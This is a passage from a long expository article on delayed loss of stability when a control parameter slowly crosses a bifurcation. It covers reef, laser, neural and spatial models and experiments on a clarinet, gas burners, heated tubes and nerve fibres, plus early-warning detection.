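The number of fish in the coexistence state stays the same under heavier fishing, but each fish must eat more to offset the losses. That requires more algae, which can spread only where coral recedes. In the simulations, coral changes about a hundred times more slowly than algae, so if fishing increases too quickly, the coral does not recede in time, food runs short and the fish decline. Fish in small groups are also less willing to feed in the open, so each one eats less as numbers fall. Past a certain point, the decline becomes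 self-reinforcing, the fish and coral collapse, and algae take over.

To rule out an ordinary bifurcation as the cause of collapse, Antidze and colleagues stopped each ramp just before the fishing level at which the coexistence state would disappear or lose stability in the limit where coral changes infinitely slowly. For one set of parameters, they calculated a critical rate of about 4.66 × 10^−6, in units of fishing effort per unit of the coral's slow time. In simulations, the reef collapsed at a rate of 4 × 10^−3 and followed the coexistence state at 3 × 10^−6.

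These two runs are consistent with the calculated rate but do not test it closely, since one is more than a thousand times faster than the other. The calculated rate is the one at which the geometry of the equations first allows a canard, a solution that follows an unstable state, to lead out of coexistence. For other parameters, the reef can also collapse without a canard if the ramp is fast enough.

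With different parameters and a slow ramp of 10^−4, the same model behaves like the nerve cell under a rising current. The coexistence state loses stability through a Hopf bifurcation, and the populations oscillate around it. These oscillations first shrink, then grow until the reef collapses. Antidze and colleagues consider this case less relevant to real reefs because solutions that start near coexistence typically collapse without such oscillations.

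## Do other instabilities and spatially extended systems show the same delay?

The entry–exit rule depends only on how fast a disturbance shrinks and grows, so it also applies at a steady bifurcation, where a real eigenvalue passes through zero and a steady state loses stability without oscillating. The delay can be as long as at a Hopf bifurcation, but much weaker influences destroy it.

### The laser threshold

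A laser stays dark until its pump, which supplies the energy, passes a threshold. Erneux and Mandel (1986), in *Imperfect Bifurcation with a Slowly-Varying Control Parameter*, reduced the standard equations for two types of laser to a single equation. In its simplest form, it is

y′ = μy − y³ + δ, with μ = μ₀ + εt

Here y is the strength of the light, μ rises with the pump, and δ is a small constant push, which Erneux and Mandel call an imperfection. It represents impurities and other irregularities.

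Without the push, the dark state (y = 0) is steady at every pump setting. A small disturbance shrinks and then grows as in the linear model, so the laser lights up at μ = −μ₀, however slow the ramp. If the ramp starts further below the threshold, the laser lights up later. When the pump is ramped back down, the light fades almost in step with it, without a comparable delay.

Scharpf, Squicciarini and colleagues (1987) reported the delay at the threshold of an argon laser in *Experimental observation of a delayed bifurcation*. In *Critical slowing down at a bifurcation*, Tredicce, Lippi and colleagues (2004) swept the voltage of a small semiconductor laser up and down. At about 5 sweeps per second, the laser came on at 1.78 volts with no visible delay. At 40,000 sweeps per second over the same range, it came on suddenly at a clearly higher voltage but still went out at 1.78 volts. They call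 this delay "dynamical hysteresis".

The noiseless theory predicts the same delay at both speeds. The difference suggests that something else limited the delay, probably the faint light that a laser emits at random even below its threshold. If the delay grows as the square root of the ramp rate, it would be about ninety times shorter at the slower speed, too short to see. El Amili, Gredat and colleagues measured the delay in another semiconductor laser at a range of sweep frequencies and found that it followed the predicted scaling law (*Experimental study of the delayed threshold phenomenon in a class-A VECSEL*).

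### Why a small push matters more without rotation

The effects of a constant push nearly cancel at a Hopf bifurcation because the disturbance rotates. Without rotation, they add up. If the ramp starts early, the push alone produces a disturbance of size

δ √(2π/ε) exp(μ²/2ε)

once μ is well past the threshold. At a Hopf bifurcation, the same push produces a disturbance that is smaller by the factor exp(−ω₀²/2ε), which is 5 × 10^−55 for ω₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001. The table compares the two cases in the linear equation at that ramp rate. The ramp starts at μ = −1, so the exit would be near μ = 1 without a push.

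| Push δ | μ at which the disturbance reaches 0.1, steady bifurcation | μ at which it reaches 0.1, Hopf bifurcation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 10^−6 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 10^−9 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 10^−20 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The first row also describes a steady state that moves at speed ε, because its motion adds a term of that size to the equation. When the ramp is a hundred times slower, the exit at the steady bifurcation falls from 0.03 to 0.007, while the exit at the Hopf bifurcation stays at 0.50. In complex time, the eigenvalue of the steady bifurcation vanishes on the real axis, at the threshold itself, so no path leads around that point.

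Erneux and Mandel found that the large delay disappears once the imperfection is of order ε, or of order ε^¾ if the nonlinear term is cubic. Some delay returns when the imperfection is well below that size, but the memory effect, in which the starting point determines the exit point, requires a far smaller imperfection. For a ramp from −0.5 at ε = 0.001 with a starting disturbance of 0.1, the imperfection must be below about 10^−57.

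The direction in which a steady state moves can also determine where the system goes. In one example, the steady states x = λ and x = aλ, with a < 1, cross and exchange stability as λ rises through zero. The system first follows x = aλ. If a is negative, this state falls as λ rises, so the system lags above it and moves up to the new stable state after the crossing. If a is positive, the state rises and the system lags below it. There is no stable state below x = aλ after the crossing, so x decreases without bound.

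### Folds

At a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable steady state merge and disappear. Past the fold, the system has no nearby steady state to follow, even an unstable one, so it soon drifts away from where the two states merged.

For the standard example x′ = p + x², with p = εt, the exact solution becomes infinite at p ≈ 2.34ε^⅔. This lag past p = 0 is 0.023 at ε = 0.001 and 0.0011 at ε = 0.00001. It does not depend on where the ramp started, provided the system had time to settle.

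The equation y′ = y² + μy + δ connects the fold to the steady bifurcation. With δ = 0 and a small starting disturbance, the jump comes near μ = −μ₀. A positive δ replaces the bifurcation at μ = 0 with a fold at μ = −2√δ. If δ equals the ramp rate ε, the equation has the exact solution y = −ε/μ, which becomes infinite at μ = 0. The jump then comes slightly after the fold, but not after the original bifurcation point.

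### Systems that change in steps

Some systems change in discrete steps, such as an insect population counted once a year or a neural network in training. A map gives the next state as a function of the present one. Near a steady state, each step multiplies a small disturbance by a factor m, which changes slowly along the ramp. After N steps,

ln |x_N| = ln |x₀| + ln |m₁| + ln |m₂| + … + ln |m_N|

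The steady state is stable while |m| is below 1. The disturbance regains its starting size when the logarithms of the factors sum to zero, which is the entry–exit rule with a sum in place of an integral. If m rises steadily from 0.5, the exit is at about m = 1.60, slightly further above 1 than the start was below it, because multiplying by 0.5 shrinks a disturbance more than multiplying by 1.5 enlarges it.

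The effect of a constant push depends on how the factor m reaches size 1. If m passes through +1, successive pushes add up, as at a steady bifurcation. If m passes through −1, as in the clarinet map of Bergeot and colleagues, successive pushes nearly cancel because the disturbance changes sign at every step. The clarinet's delay can therefore persist even though its silent state moves as the blowing pressure rises. In a map with two or more variables, a complex pair of factors can also reach size 1, which is the counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation.

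### Different places, different times

A chemical mixture or a sheet of nerve tissue can lose stability at different times in different places. The complex Ginzburg–Landau equation is a standard model of such a medium near a Hopf bifurcation. Goh and colleagues studied it in the form

∂A/∂t = (μ + iω₀)A − (1 + iα)|A|²A + √ε I(x) + εd ∂²A/∂x²

Here A is the oscillation's complex amplitude at position x, I(x) is a push whose strength varies with x, and the last term is diffusion, which couples neighbouring places. Without diffusion, each place obeys its own version of Shishkova's equation. The gap that eventually drives a place away from the old state is proportional to the push there, so places with a weaker push jump later.

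Diffusion smooths the push before it takes effect. Let g(x, s) be the push after it has diffused for a time s. Goh and colleagues found that a ramp that starts early enough must end, at each x, near the value of μ that satisfies

μ² = ω₀² − ε ln 2π − 2ε ln |g(x, μ + iω₀)|

The diffusion time in this formula is a complex number because the calculation follows the solution through complex time, as it does for Shishkova's equation. These values of μ, plotted against x, form the space–time buffer curve, which replaces the single buffer point of a system without spatial variation.

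The table gives the curve for the push I(x) = exp(−x²/4), with ω₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

| Position x | Latest jump without diffusion | Latest jump with diffusion (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.07 |

Diffusion carries the push outwards, so the jump happens earlier in the outer places. Goh and colleagues' simulations agreed well with the curve for several shapes of push. The push affects the timing of the jump only through its logarithm, so moderate differences in the push have little effect. When Goh and colleagues made the push two-thirds stronger on one side of the medium than on the other, the formula gave jumps at 0.49 and 0.50.

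The jump can therefore happen at very different values of μ in different places only if the push is extremely weak somewhere, so even weak noise can reduce these differences. By the rough formula for the noise-limited delay, noise of strength 10^−11 would cause the jump at x = 10 by μ = 0.71. Noise stronger than about 4 × 10^−6 would make the whole medium jump before μ = 0.5.

Like the push, the starting disturbance spreads by diffusion and can cause the jump. In a run that started at μ = −0.2 with ω₀ = 1, the starting disturbance ended the delay in the middle of the medium, and the push ended it further out. Diffusion changes the disturbance's local size during the ramp, so the jump no longer happens as far past the bifurcation as the ramp started before it.

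Kaper and Vo (2018), in *Delayed bifurcation phenomena in reaction–diffusion equations*, found the same pattern in a model of hormone-secreting pituitary cells that pass current to their neighbours. They slowly lowered a current shared by all the cells and added a fixed current that was strongest in the middle. The delay was almost the same everywhere without coupling, but when the cells were coupled, the middle ones jumped first. Stronger coupling shortened the delay in the middle cells and hardly changed it in distant ones. They found similar results in five other models, including the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and a model of an oscillating chemical reaction.

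### Patterns that lose stability

The steady state can itself be a pattern. In *Slowly varying control parameters, delayed bifurcations, and the stability of spikes*, Tzou, Ward and Kolokolnikov (2015) studied a narrow peak, or spike, in the concentration of a substance that promotes its own production. A second substance, an inhibitor, limits the spike. If the inhibitor responds too slowly, the spike's height begins to oscillate.

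Tzou and colleagues raised the inhibitor response time from 1.5 at a rate of 0.005, past the static threshold of about 2.114. The entry–exit calculation predicted a jump at 2.828, and in the simulation the oscillation reached their chosen size at about 2.75. The equilibrium spike has the same shape at every response time, so the ramp does not push the spike away from its steady state.

A spike can also cross the threshold without any outside change. On a finite interval, an off-centre spike drifts slowly towards the middle, and its stability depends on its position. For some parameter values, it passes through an unstable zone on the way. Tzou and colleagues found that if the spike had first spent long enough in the stable zone, it could cross the unstable zone before its oscillations grew large.

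Their third example has a real eigenvalue. Below a certain supply of raw material, two equal spikes become unstable to competition, in which one grows while the other collapses. The delay survives even though both spikes change height during the ramp, because they change equally. Symmetry thus preserves the delay, as rotation does at a Hopf bifurcation, as long as nothing disturbs the symmetry. For one setting, competition begins at a supply rate of 4.635, and the two-spike state disappears in a fold at 4.621. With enough delay, the system can reach the fold before either spike collapses.

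### A nerve cable that never fires

Bilinsky and Baer slowly increased the current injected into one end of a long nerve cable in several models. The current weakens with distance, so at any moment different parts of the cable are at different stages of the ramp. One of the models represents a dendrite (a branch on which a nerve cell receives signals) covered with small excitable spines. Large oscillations appeared only far from the injection site, and changing the initial current could move them elsewhere. Bilinsky and Baer call these effects spatial delay and spatial memory.

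Hodgkin and Huxley, who devised the standard model of an excitable nerve cable, asserted that a current could rise without ever making the cable fire. Bilinsky and Baer also showed mathematically that this is correct for the model if the current rises slowly enough and the cable is long enough. They call this failure to fire "complete accommodation".

### Following the rhythm of speech

Theta rhythms, at 4 to 8 cycles per second (Hz), may help the auditory cortex divide speech into syllables. But speech can slow to about 1 Hz, and an oscillator with a faster natural rhythm tends to fire before the next syllable arrives. In *Dynamical mechanisms of flexible phase-locking in cortical theta oscillators*, Wang and Pittman-Polletta (2026) used an eight-variable model to show how a delayed Hopf bifurcation can prevent this early firing.

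On its own, the model fires at 7 Hz, or once every 143 milliseconds. Wang and Pittman-Polletta stimulated it with strong current pulses, each lasting a quarter of a cycle. The model followed pulses at rates down to 2 Hz, which required it to stay silent between pulses for much longer than its own period.

Each pulse triggers a burst of spikes that builds up an inhibitory potassium current, which takes about half a second to decay. This current acts as the moving control parameter. As it falls, the cell's quiet state becomes unstable at a Hopf point, but the cell stays near that state for a while, with only small voltage oscillations. In simulations, cells that started further on the stable side stayed longer on the unstable side.

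When Wang and Pittman-Polletta removed the potassium current and retuned the model to 7 Hz, it could not follow pulses even at 5.5 Hz. They also tested a second, faster inhibitory current, the M-current, in models tuned to 1.4 Hz. The full model followed pulses down to 0.7 Hz, but the version without the M-current failed below 1.1 Hz.

The model without the M-current still passes through a Hopf point, but it leaves the quiet state almost immediately afterward, wherever it started. Wang and Pittman-Polletta attribute this mainly to an equilibrium of the whole system just past the Hopf point, where the potassium current, and with it the control parameter, stops changing. The general entry–exit rule divides the growth rate by the parameter's speed, so near the equilibrium much growth accumulates over a very small change in the parameter. The eigenvalues also become real soon after the threshold,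 which may shorten the delay further.

The delay plays little part in the cell's own 7 Hz rhythm and matters only after a strong pulse. The model contains no noise, so the simulations do not show how much of the delay would remain with the random opening and closing of ion channels in a living cell.

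## Has the delay been measured in experiments?

Experimenters have found oscillation starting late at Hopf bifurcations in a reed instrument, gas burners, a heated tube and nerve fibres. Measuring the delay requires both the parameter value at which oscillation begins during a ramp and the static threshold of the same apparatus. The static threshold is often harder to obtain. It can come from a fitted model, from long runs at many fixed settings, or from the point where the oscillation dies out when the parameter is lowered again. Any error in it shifts every measured delay by the same amount.

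### A clarinet with an artificial mouth

Bergeot and colleagues replaced the clarinet player with a small Plexiglas box in which a foam pad served as the lower lip. The instrument was a clarinet mouthpiece and barrel on a plastic tube with no finger holes or bell, and it played at about 160 Hz. A valve adjusted the air supply every 40 microseconds to keep the blowing pressure on its planned course, and a 120-litre tank smoothed the flow.

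In each run, the pressure rose from 0.2 kPa at a constant rate until a few seconds after the tube began to sound, then fell. Bergeot and colleagues used six ramp rates, with three runs at each, and the rate agreed to within about 1% across repeats. The table shows how long each ramp took to reach the estimated static threshold of 4.01 kPa.

| Ramp rate (kPa/s) | Time from the start to 4.01 kPa | Cycles of the note in that time | Static threshold calculated from these runs (kPa) |
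|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 38 s | 6,100 | 3.98 |
| 0.140 | 27 s | 4,400 | 3.97 |
| 0.233 | 16 s | 2,600 | 4.07 |
| 0.752 | 5.1 s | 810 | 4.24 |
| 1.558 | 2.4 s | 390 | 4.58 |
| 2.702 | 1.4 s | 230 | 4.74 |

The last column comes from a formula that needs two properties of the reed, one of which is the pressure that closes it. Bergeot and colleagues read both from the curve of airflow against pressure before the sound began. This curve peaks at a third of the closing pressure. Their flowmeter took about 0.3 seconds to respond, so on the three faster ramps the peak appeared too late and the calculated threshold was too high. They therefore averaged the values from the three slowest ramps and used the result, 4.01 kPa, throughout.

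They defined the onset as the moment when the root-mean-square pressure in the mouthpiece reached four times the background noise. The noise averaged 0.01 kPa, about 0.35% of the full note's pressure, so the threshold was roughly 1.4% of that pressure.

The onset came above the calculated threshold of 4.01 kPa in every run, and the delay grew with the ramp rate. Repeated runs differed little. However, the calculated threshold is probably too low. When the pressure fell, the real instrument went silent near 4.5 kPa, whereas simulations of the three slowest ramps went silent close to 4.01 kPa. A dying oscillation follows the pressure fairly closely, so the pressure at which it stops is a reasonable independent estimate of the threshold. Bergeot and colleagues suspect an error in the fitted reed properties and note that the onset still came late relative to 4.5 kPa.

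Moving the threshold from 4.01 to 4.5 kPa shortens every delay by about half a kilopascal. The trend with ramp rate stays the same, but the ratios between the delays change, especially for the slow ramps, where the delay is shortest. This makes the square-root law hard to test. If noise limits the delay, the law predicts that the 27-fold range of ramp rates should produce roughly a fivefold range of delays, but the measured range depends on the uncertain threshold. Bergeot and colleagues compare only the direction of the trend with the noisy theory.

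The instrument also sounded over a wider range of pressures when the pressure was falling than when it was rising. Changes in the reed do not seem to fully explain this difference. Reeds are slightly viscoelastic, so their stiffness depends on how they have recently been bent, and this could in principle produce such a loop without any delay. But simulations with fixed reed properties also produced a loop, and on the three slowest ramps the reed's change between rise and fall moved the calculated threshold by no more than about 0.1 kPa. Ordinary hysteresis between two stable states is not the cause either, because the amplitude approached zero continuously as the pressure fell, which shows that the bifurcation is supercritical.

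### Signs that noise set the delay

Without noise, the ramp rate should hardly have affected the onset pressure. For a loss-free clarinet with the same closing pressure (about 10.1 kPa) and starting pressure, the entry–exit rule predicts onset near 8.6 kPa at all six rates. In earlier noiseless simulations, Bergeot and colleagues found onset pressures far above the measured ones, and they attribute most of the difference to noise.

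How fast the sound grew is further evidence. Without noise, the jump would come at the same pressure, and so at the same growth rate, on every ramp. If noise limits the delay, the growth rate at the jump should be higher on faster ramps. Bergeot and colleagues fitted an exponential to the first half of each onset and found that the sound grew faster in time on faster ramps. This comparison does not depend on the estimate of the static threshold.

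On the faster ramps, the sound took less time to grow by a given factor, but the blowing pressure rose further during that time. A plot of loudness against pressure would therefore show a less abrupt onset on a faster ramp.

Bergeot and colleagues also conclude that raising the pressure steadily to find an instrument's static threshold does not show how the instrument behaves near that threshold. They conclude that slowing the sweep helps only a little, as one would expect from the square-root law.

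### When the pressure stops rising

In a second set of runs, the pressure rose much faster, from about 0.1 to 7 kPa, and then stayed there. Bergeot and colleagues used four rise times and recorded fifteen runs for each. They discarded runs in which the tube squeaked at a higher pitch for a long time or took more than 400 milliseconds to build up its sound. To detect the sound earlier, they tracked only the note's first harmonic, because less background noise falls in such a narrow frequency band.

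| Average rise time | Ramp rate (kPa/s) | Time between 4.01 kPa and the stop | Cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 s | 81 | 0.04 s | 6 |
| 0.20 s | 30 | 0.10 s | 16 |
| 0.46 s | 13 | 0.22 s | 36 |
| 0.92 s | 7.4 | 0.40 s | 65 |

In all four groups, the sound began close to when the pressure stopped rising. On the slowest of these ramps, the instrument had by then been above its static threshold for about 65 cycles with almost no audible sound.

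The measurements fit the idea that a disturbance was already growing unnoticed before the pressure stopped rising, and then continued to grow at the constant rate for 7 kPa. On this account, the stop itself did not set off the sound, though the timing might suggest it did. The sound grew exponentially, and at about the same speed whether the pressure had taken 0.07 or 0.92 seconds to rise. Within each group, the standard deviation of the growth time was 7% to 14% of the average. A more gradual rise delayed the onset but did not make it softer.

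The final pressure was the same in all these runs, so they do not show how the growth depends on it. Bergeot and colleagues say that this would need further measurements. Runs at a lower final pressure would also help to explain the timing. For example, disturbances grow much more slowly at 5 kPa than at 7 kPa, so at 5 kPa the sound should begin well after the stop if growth is the cause, but still close to it if the stop sets off the sound. Bergeot, Almeida and colleagues had varied the final pressure, the slope and the resting opening of the reed in an earlier conference paper, *Measurement of attack transients in a clarinet* (2012), to compare a blown clarinet with their simplified model.

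### A burner ramped a hundred times

A flame in a closed chamber can drive sound, because a pressure wave disturbs the flame and the flame's changing heat output adds energy to the wave. Lord Rayleigh explained in 1894 that the sound grows when the heat is added at greatest compression. Engineers call this a thermoacoustic instability. It is a serious problem in gas turbines and rockets. The engines of the Saturn V needed 2,000 full-scale tests before they were free of it.

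Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, studied a laboratory burner that mixes methane with air. Their control parameter was the equivalence ratio, the fuel–air ratio divided by the ratio at which there is just enough air to burn all the fuel. When unstable, the burner produces a tone at about 150 Hz and more than 150 decibels, and turbulence in the gas adds strong random noise to the system.

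They first made a long recording at each of a series of fixed equivalence ratios. At low values the burner was quiet apart from small fluctuations, and at high values it was loud. In between, it switched irregularly between the two. A noisy system behaves this way near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, where a quiet state and a loud one are both stable over some range of the parameter and noise can push the system from one to the other.

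Then they ramped the equivalence ratio from 0.580 to 0.635 in 4 seconds and back down in 4 seconds, holding it for 10 seconds after each ramp. They repeated this cycle 100 times. Turbulence made the amplitude jump at a different moment in each run, so they could have learned little from a single run. Bonciolini and colleagues collected the amplitudes from all 100 runs at the instant the ratio passed a given value and compared their distribution with the one recorded with the ratio held at that value. They did this at seven values, separately for the rise and the fall.

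Where both states are stable, the amplitude distribution at a fixed setting had two peaks, one for the quiet state and one for the loud state. At the same settings, the runs stayed mostly in the quiet peak while the setting was rising and mostly in the loud peak while it was falling. During the fall, the loud peak was also at a higher amplitude than when the setting was held fixed. The system therefore lagged behind its long-run behaviour in both directions.

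Unlike ordinary hysteresis, this loop should close if the ramp is slow enough. Noise switches the burner between the two states, and a long enough recording has the same distribution whichever state the burner started in. The loop appears only because a 4-second ramp leaves too little time for this switching.

The loop also means that part of the measured delay is not delayed loss of stability as defined earlier. On the way up, a burner that is still quiet in the two-state range is in a stable state, and is late only in the sense that noise would eventually make it switch. A run follows an unstable state only if it stays quiet beyond the end of that range.

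### The model oscillator and faster ramps

Bonciolini and colleagues measured only one ramp rate. To find out how the rate matters, they used a model of the burner's dominant sound wave:

p″ + ω₀²p = (2ν + κp² − μp⁴)p′ + ξ(t)

Here p is the sound pressure, ω₀ is the angular frequency and ξ is white noise that stands for turbulence. The constant ν is the growth rate of small disturbances and plays the part of the equivalence ratio. The term with κ strengthens the growth of larger oscillations, which makes the bifurcation subcritical, and the term with μ limits them. (In this equation μ is a fixed positive constant, unlike the growth rate μ of the linear model.)

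With their values κ = 8 and μ = 2, and with the noise left out, an oscillation of steady amplitude A must satisfy

ν + A² − A⁴/8 = 0

This gives a loud state for all ν above −2, while the quiet state is stable for all ν below 0, so both states are stable for −2 < ν < 0. The loud state has an amplitude of 2 where it first appears and 2.8 at the static threshold, so even without any delay the system would jump to a large oscillation.

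Bonciolini and colleagues raised ν from −4.5 to 5.5 at various speeds. They simulated many runs and also solved a Fokker–Planck equation, which gives the probability of each amplitude over time. The two methods agreed closely. With a faster ramp, the amplitude first passed a chosen danger level at a higher value of ν on average, but it did so sooner.

That trend matches a noise-limited delay, but the mechanism is only partly the same. The two ramps they examined most closely lasted 1 second and 0.2 seconds. Before the threshold, the linear part of the model would shrink a disturbance by less than a factor of three on the slower ramp and by less than a fifth on the faster one. The quiet state is also noisy, with fluctuations at the start of the ramp about an eighth as large as the final oscillation. A disturbance therefore has very little earlier decay to make up for, and most of the delay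 in this model is the time a moderate disturbance takes to grow large while the parameter keeps moving.

The model oscillates at 120 Hz and the burner at about 150 Hz, and the model's ramps were at least four times faster than the real ramp, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in the burner. Bonciolini and Noiray's air-flow ramps provide direct evidence from a real burner.

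### Noise in a heated tube

The jumps in the burner were late on average. Unni, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Interplay between random fluctuations and rate dependent phenomena at slow passage*, examined how much individual transitions vary in a heated tube, using the heater's power as the control parameter. When they raised the power extremely slowly, the tube began to sound at a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. When they changed it faster, the transition was often delayed, but noise made it highly variable.

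They also found that the ramp rate stops mattering once the initial disturbance has decayed to the level of the noise. The unstable oscillation around the quiet state acts as a boundary between disturbances that die away and larger ones that grow. As the power rises, this boundary shrinks, but so does the initial disturbance. If the ramp is fast, the boundary can reach the disturbance before the disturbance has died away, and the tube begins to sound. If the disturbance falls to the noise level first, noise carries the system across the boundary at an unpredictable moment.

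Unni and colleagues use this result to warn engineers, who often work from stability maps calculated without noise. A noisy system can leave the quiet state well inside the region where such a map shows it to be stable. In a subcritical system, noise can thus cause the transition before the static threshold, while the ramp tends to delay it. An onset observed near the threshold may result from both effects and does not prove that either is weak.

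### Nerve fibres

Long before there was a theory of delayed bifurcations, physiologists ran current ramps on nerve fibres to study accommodation, the rise in a nerve's firing threshold when the current increases slowly. Guttman (1968), in *Temperature Dependence of Accommodation and Excitation in Space-Clamped Axons*, applied linear current ramps to squid nerve fibres at temperatures from 5 to 35°C and, for comparison, stimulated them with pulses, some lasting only 50 microseconds.

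The experiment tested the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which imply that a temperature rise of ten degrees changes accommodation and ordinary excitation by the same factor. The measured factor was 44% higher for accommodation, and Guttman concluded that the equations need modification on this point. Because the equations were inaccurate for the response to a slowly rising current, a delay calculated from them for a current ramp need not apply in detail to a living fibre.

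The later squid measurements by Jakobsson and Guttman come closer to testing delayed bifurcation. As the ramp slowed, the firing threshold first rose and then fell. Only the fall points to a delay limited by noise, since the lag of the nerve's recovery processes could explain the rise.

More recent work on rat nerve cells has the same ambiguity. *The effects of membrane potential oscillations on the excitability* reports experiments that applied current ramps of different steepness to brainstem cells that control muscles. On steeper ramps, firing appeared to begin at a higher current, while the voltage at which it began did not change significantly. Earlier studies of similar cells in the spinal cord had found that they fire more readily when the current rises faster. A noise-limited delay would produce a higher onset current on a steeper ramp, but so would a fixed voltage threshold without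 any delayed loss of stability, because the voltage across a cell's membrane always lags somewhat behind the current. The paper attributes the results to the interaction of sodium and potassium channels.

### Chemical and driven oscillators

Strizhak and Menzinger (1996), in *Slow passage through a supercritical Hopf bifurcation*, reported a delayed response in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that can change colour back and forth for a long time. They used a batch reactor, which is closed, so the reaction uses up its ingredients and the composition drifts through the threshold by itself. The drift is smooth, but the experimenter has less control over its speed and starting point than if a valve or a heater set the ramp.

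Other experiments have used a parametrically driven oscillator, in which an outside signal varies one of the system's properties. *An experimental study of slow passage through Hopf and pitchfork bifurcations* (Premraj, Suresh and colleagues, 2016) examined slow passage in an oscillator of this kind. *Control of bifurcation-delay of slow passage effect by delayed self-feedback* (2017) added a feedback loop that returned the oscillator's signal to it after a set time.

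A longer feedback time shortened the delay at the Hopf bifurcation while the driving signal rose and lengthened it while the signal fell. Experiments confirmed these numerical results, which also held when the simulations included noise. An effect on the delay is expected, because this kind of feedback changes the eigenvalues, and therefore the static threshold and the growth and decay on either side of it.

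### Has anyone seen the memory effect or a buffer point?

The clarinet and burner experiments establish that the onset comes late in real systems. In the clarinet, the delay also lengthens with the ramp rate, as the theory with noise predicts. The experiments do not test the memory effect, which would require changing the starting point while keeping the ramp rate fixed. All the steady clarinet ramps began at 0.2 kPa, and all the rising burner ramps began at an equivalence ratio of 0.580.

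The heated tube comes closest to showing that the transition depends on where the ramp started, because a disturbance that has not yet decayed to the noise level can still affect the transition. But the tube has two stable states, and this effect depends on the disturbance's size rather than on the ramp's starting point.

The clarinet figures suggest that the memory effect would be hard to demonstrate. The full note was about 290 times as strong as the background noise, so a disturbance that started as large as the full note could shrink by a factor of 290 before the noise hid it. In the linear model, it would shrink by that much on a ramp that started 3.4√ε below the threshold. The entry–exit rule does not work for starts closer than about √ε, so the usable starting distances span only a factor of about three. Even if the noise were a hundred-millionth of the full note, the upper limit would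 be only 6√ε.

So the experiment is possible in principle, but it needs a fairly fast ramp and a known disturbance at the start of the ramp. Slowing the ramp would ruin the experiment unless the experimenter also moved the starting points closer to the threshold, even though a slower ramp is the natural way to approach the theory's limit.

A buffer point is much harder to detect. The ramp must start at least as far below the threshold as the buffer point lies above it. If the ramp takes n cycles of the oscillation to reach the threshold, a disturbance in the linear model shrinks by a factor of e^(πn), or about 23 for each cycle. The ramp would have to reach the threshold in less than two cycles with the clarinet's noise, and in less than six with noise of one part in a hundred million, both of which are too fast to count as slow passage.

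Many oscillators could not reach the buffer point even without noise, because it lies roughly where the growth rate is comparable to the angular frequency. In the burner model, the angular frequency is about 750 per second, while the growth rate at the end of the ramp is 5.5 per second. To reach the buffer point, the parameter would have to move more than a hundred times further than it did, and the burner would become too loud to run long before then. The best candidates for an experiment are oscillators with low frequencies and steeply rising growth rates, where the buffer point is close to the threshold and a ramp can pass it within a few cycles.

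## Can the crossing be detected or reversed before the jump?

During the delay, the system's average state looks the same as it does below the static threshold. The clarinet is silent and the burner is quiet, but small disturbances that used to die away now grow. An observer can detect this by pushing the system, by stopping the ramp and waiting, or by analysing the noise already present.

### Pushing the system

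In the linear model with ε = 0.001 and noise of 10^−8, the disturbance reaches 0.1 at μ = 0.17. If an observer pushes the system 0.001 away from its steady state, that displacement shrinks to about a third of its size in roughly ten time units at μ = −0.1, but nearly triples in the same time at μ = 0.1. To detect the crossing this way, the observer needs a push well above the noise and a sensor that can track the response.

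The test works poorly close to the threshold. At μ = 0.01, a disturbance needs about 100 time units to grow noticeably at its current rate, and the ramp changes μ by 0.1 in that time. On this ramp, the test can locate the threshold only to within about √ε, or 0.03.

Pushing the system also shortens the delay. At μ = 0.1, noise alone would have produced a disturbance of about 10^−5, so a push to 0.001 makes the disturbance a hundred times larger. The jump then comes at μ = 0.14, about 40 time units after the push instead of about 70.

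In a subcritical system, a push can cause the jump before the threshold if it carries the system past the unstable oscillation around the steady state. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, use a model in which the radius of this oscillation shrinks from 0.34 to 0.10 as the parameter moves from 0.1 to 0.01 below the threshold. A push that was harmless earlier in the ramp can therefore cause the jump later.

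A related danger is that suddenly changing the control parameter to test stability can itself start the oscillation. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith, 2026) demonstrated this in a heated tube, with the heater's voltage as the control parameter. The tube had its Hopf point at 2.26 volts, and the oscillation, once started, survived down to 2.08 volts. When the researchers raised the voltage to 2.16 volts at 3 millivolts per second, the tube stayed quiet in all ten trials. When they raised it from 0.50 to 2.16 volts within 0.3 milliseconds, the pressure fluctuations rose from 4 to 300 pascals in all ten trials. In their model, a sudden rise in the heater's temperature causes this.

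### Stopping the ramp

Stopping the ramp shows whether the system has crossed its threshold, without a push or a sensitive instrument. The system stays quiet if it is still below the threshold, but if it is above, the disturbance keeps growing until it is large enough to notice, as in the clarinet runs where the blowing pressure stopped rising.

It is hard to know how long to wait after stopping the ramp. In the example above, a ramp stopped at μ = 0.1 produces a disturbance of 0.1 after about 90 time units, while one stopped at μ = 0.03 takes about 450. Systems with very little noise take longer. Without noise, a ramp that began at −0.5 and stopped at μ = 0.1 would take 1,200 time units to bring the disturbance back to its starting size, so a short period without visible oscillations is very weak evidence that the crossing has not happened.

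Sreelatha and colleagues waited 240 seconds at each voltage to find the static threshold of their tube. Growth from 4 to 300 pascals is a factor of 75, so 240 seconds is long enough to reveal any steady growth rate above about 0.02 per second. For comparison, sound in the tube decayed at 11.9 per second with the heater off.

Stopping the parameter past the threshold does not prevent the jump, so the observer must be able to tolerate the oscillation or move the parameter back as soon as the oscillation appears.

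### Watching the noise

Noise continually gives a system small pushes, and *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains that the system's response to them carries information about its stability. As critical slowing down sets in below the threshold, the effects of successive pushes overlap more, which raises the variance of the fluctuations. Successive measurements also become more correlated. Researchers use both the variance and the correlation as early warning signals.

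In the example ramp, the variance is only about 28 times its μ = −0.5 value at the threshold, but more than a million times that value by μ = 0.1. The warning is therefore much stronger during the delay than before it, if the sensor can detect such small fluctuations. A sensor that resolves 10^−6 would register the growth about 100 time units before the jump, while one that resolves only 0.001 would register it about 30 time units before.

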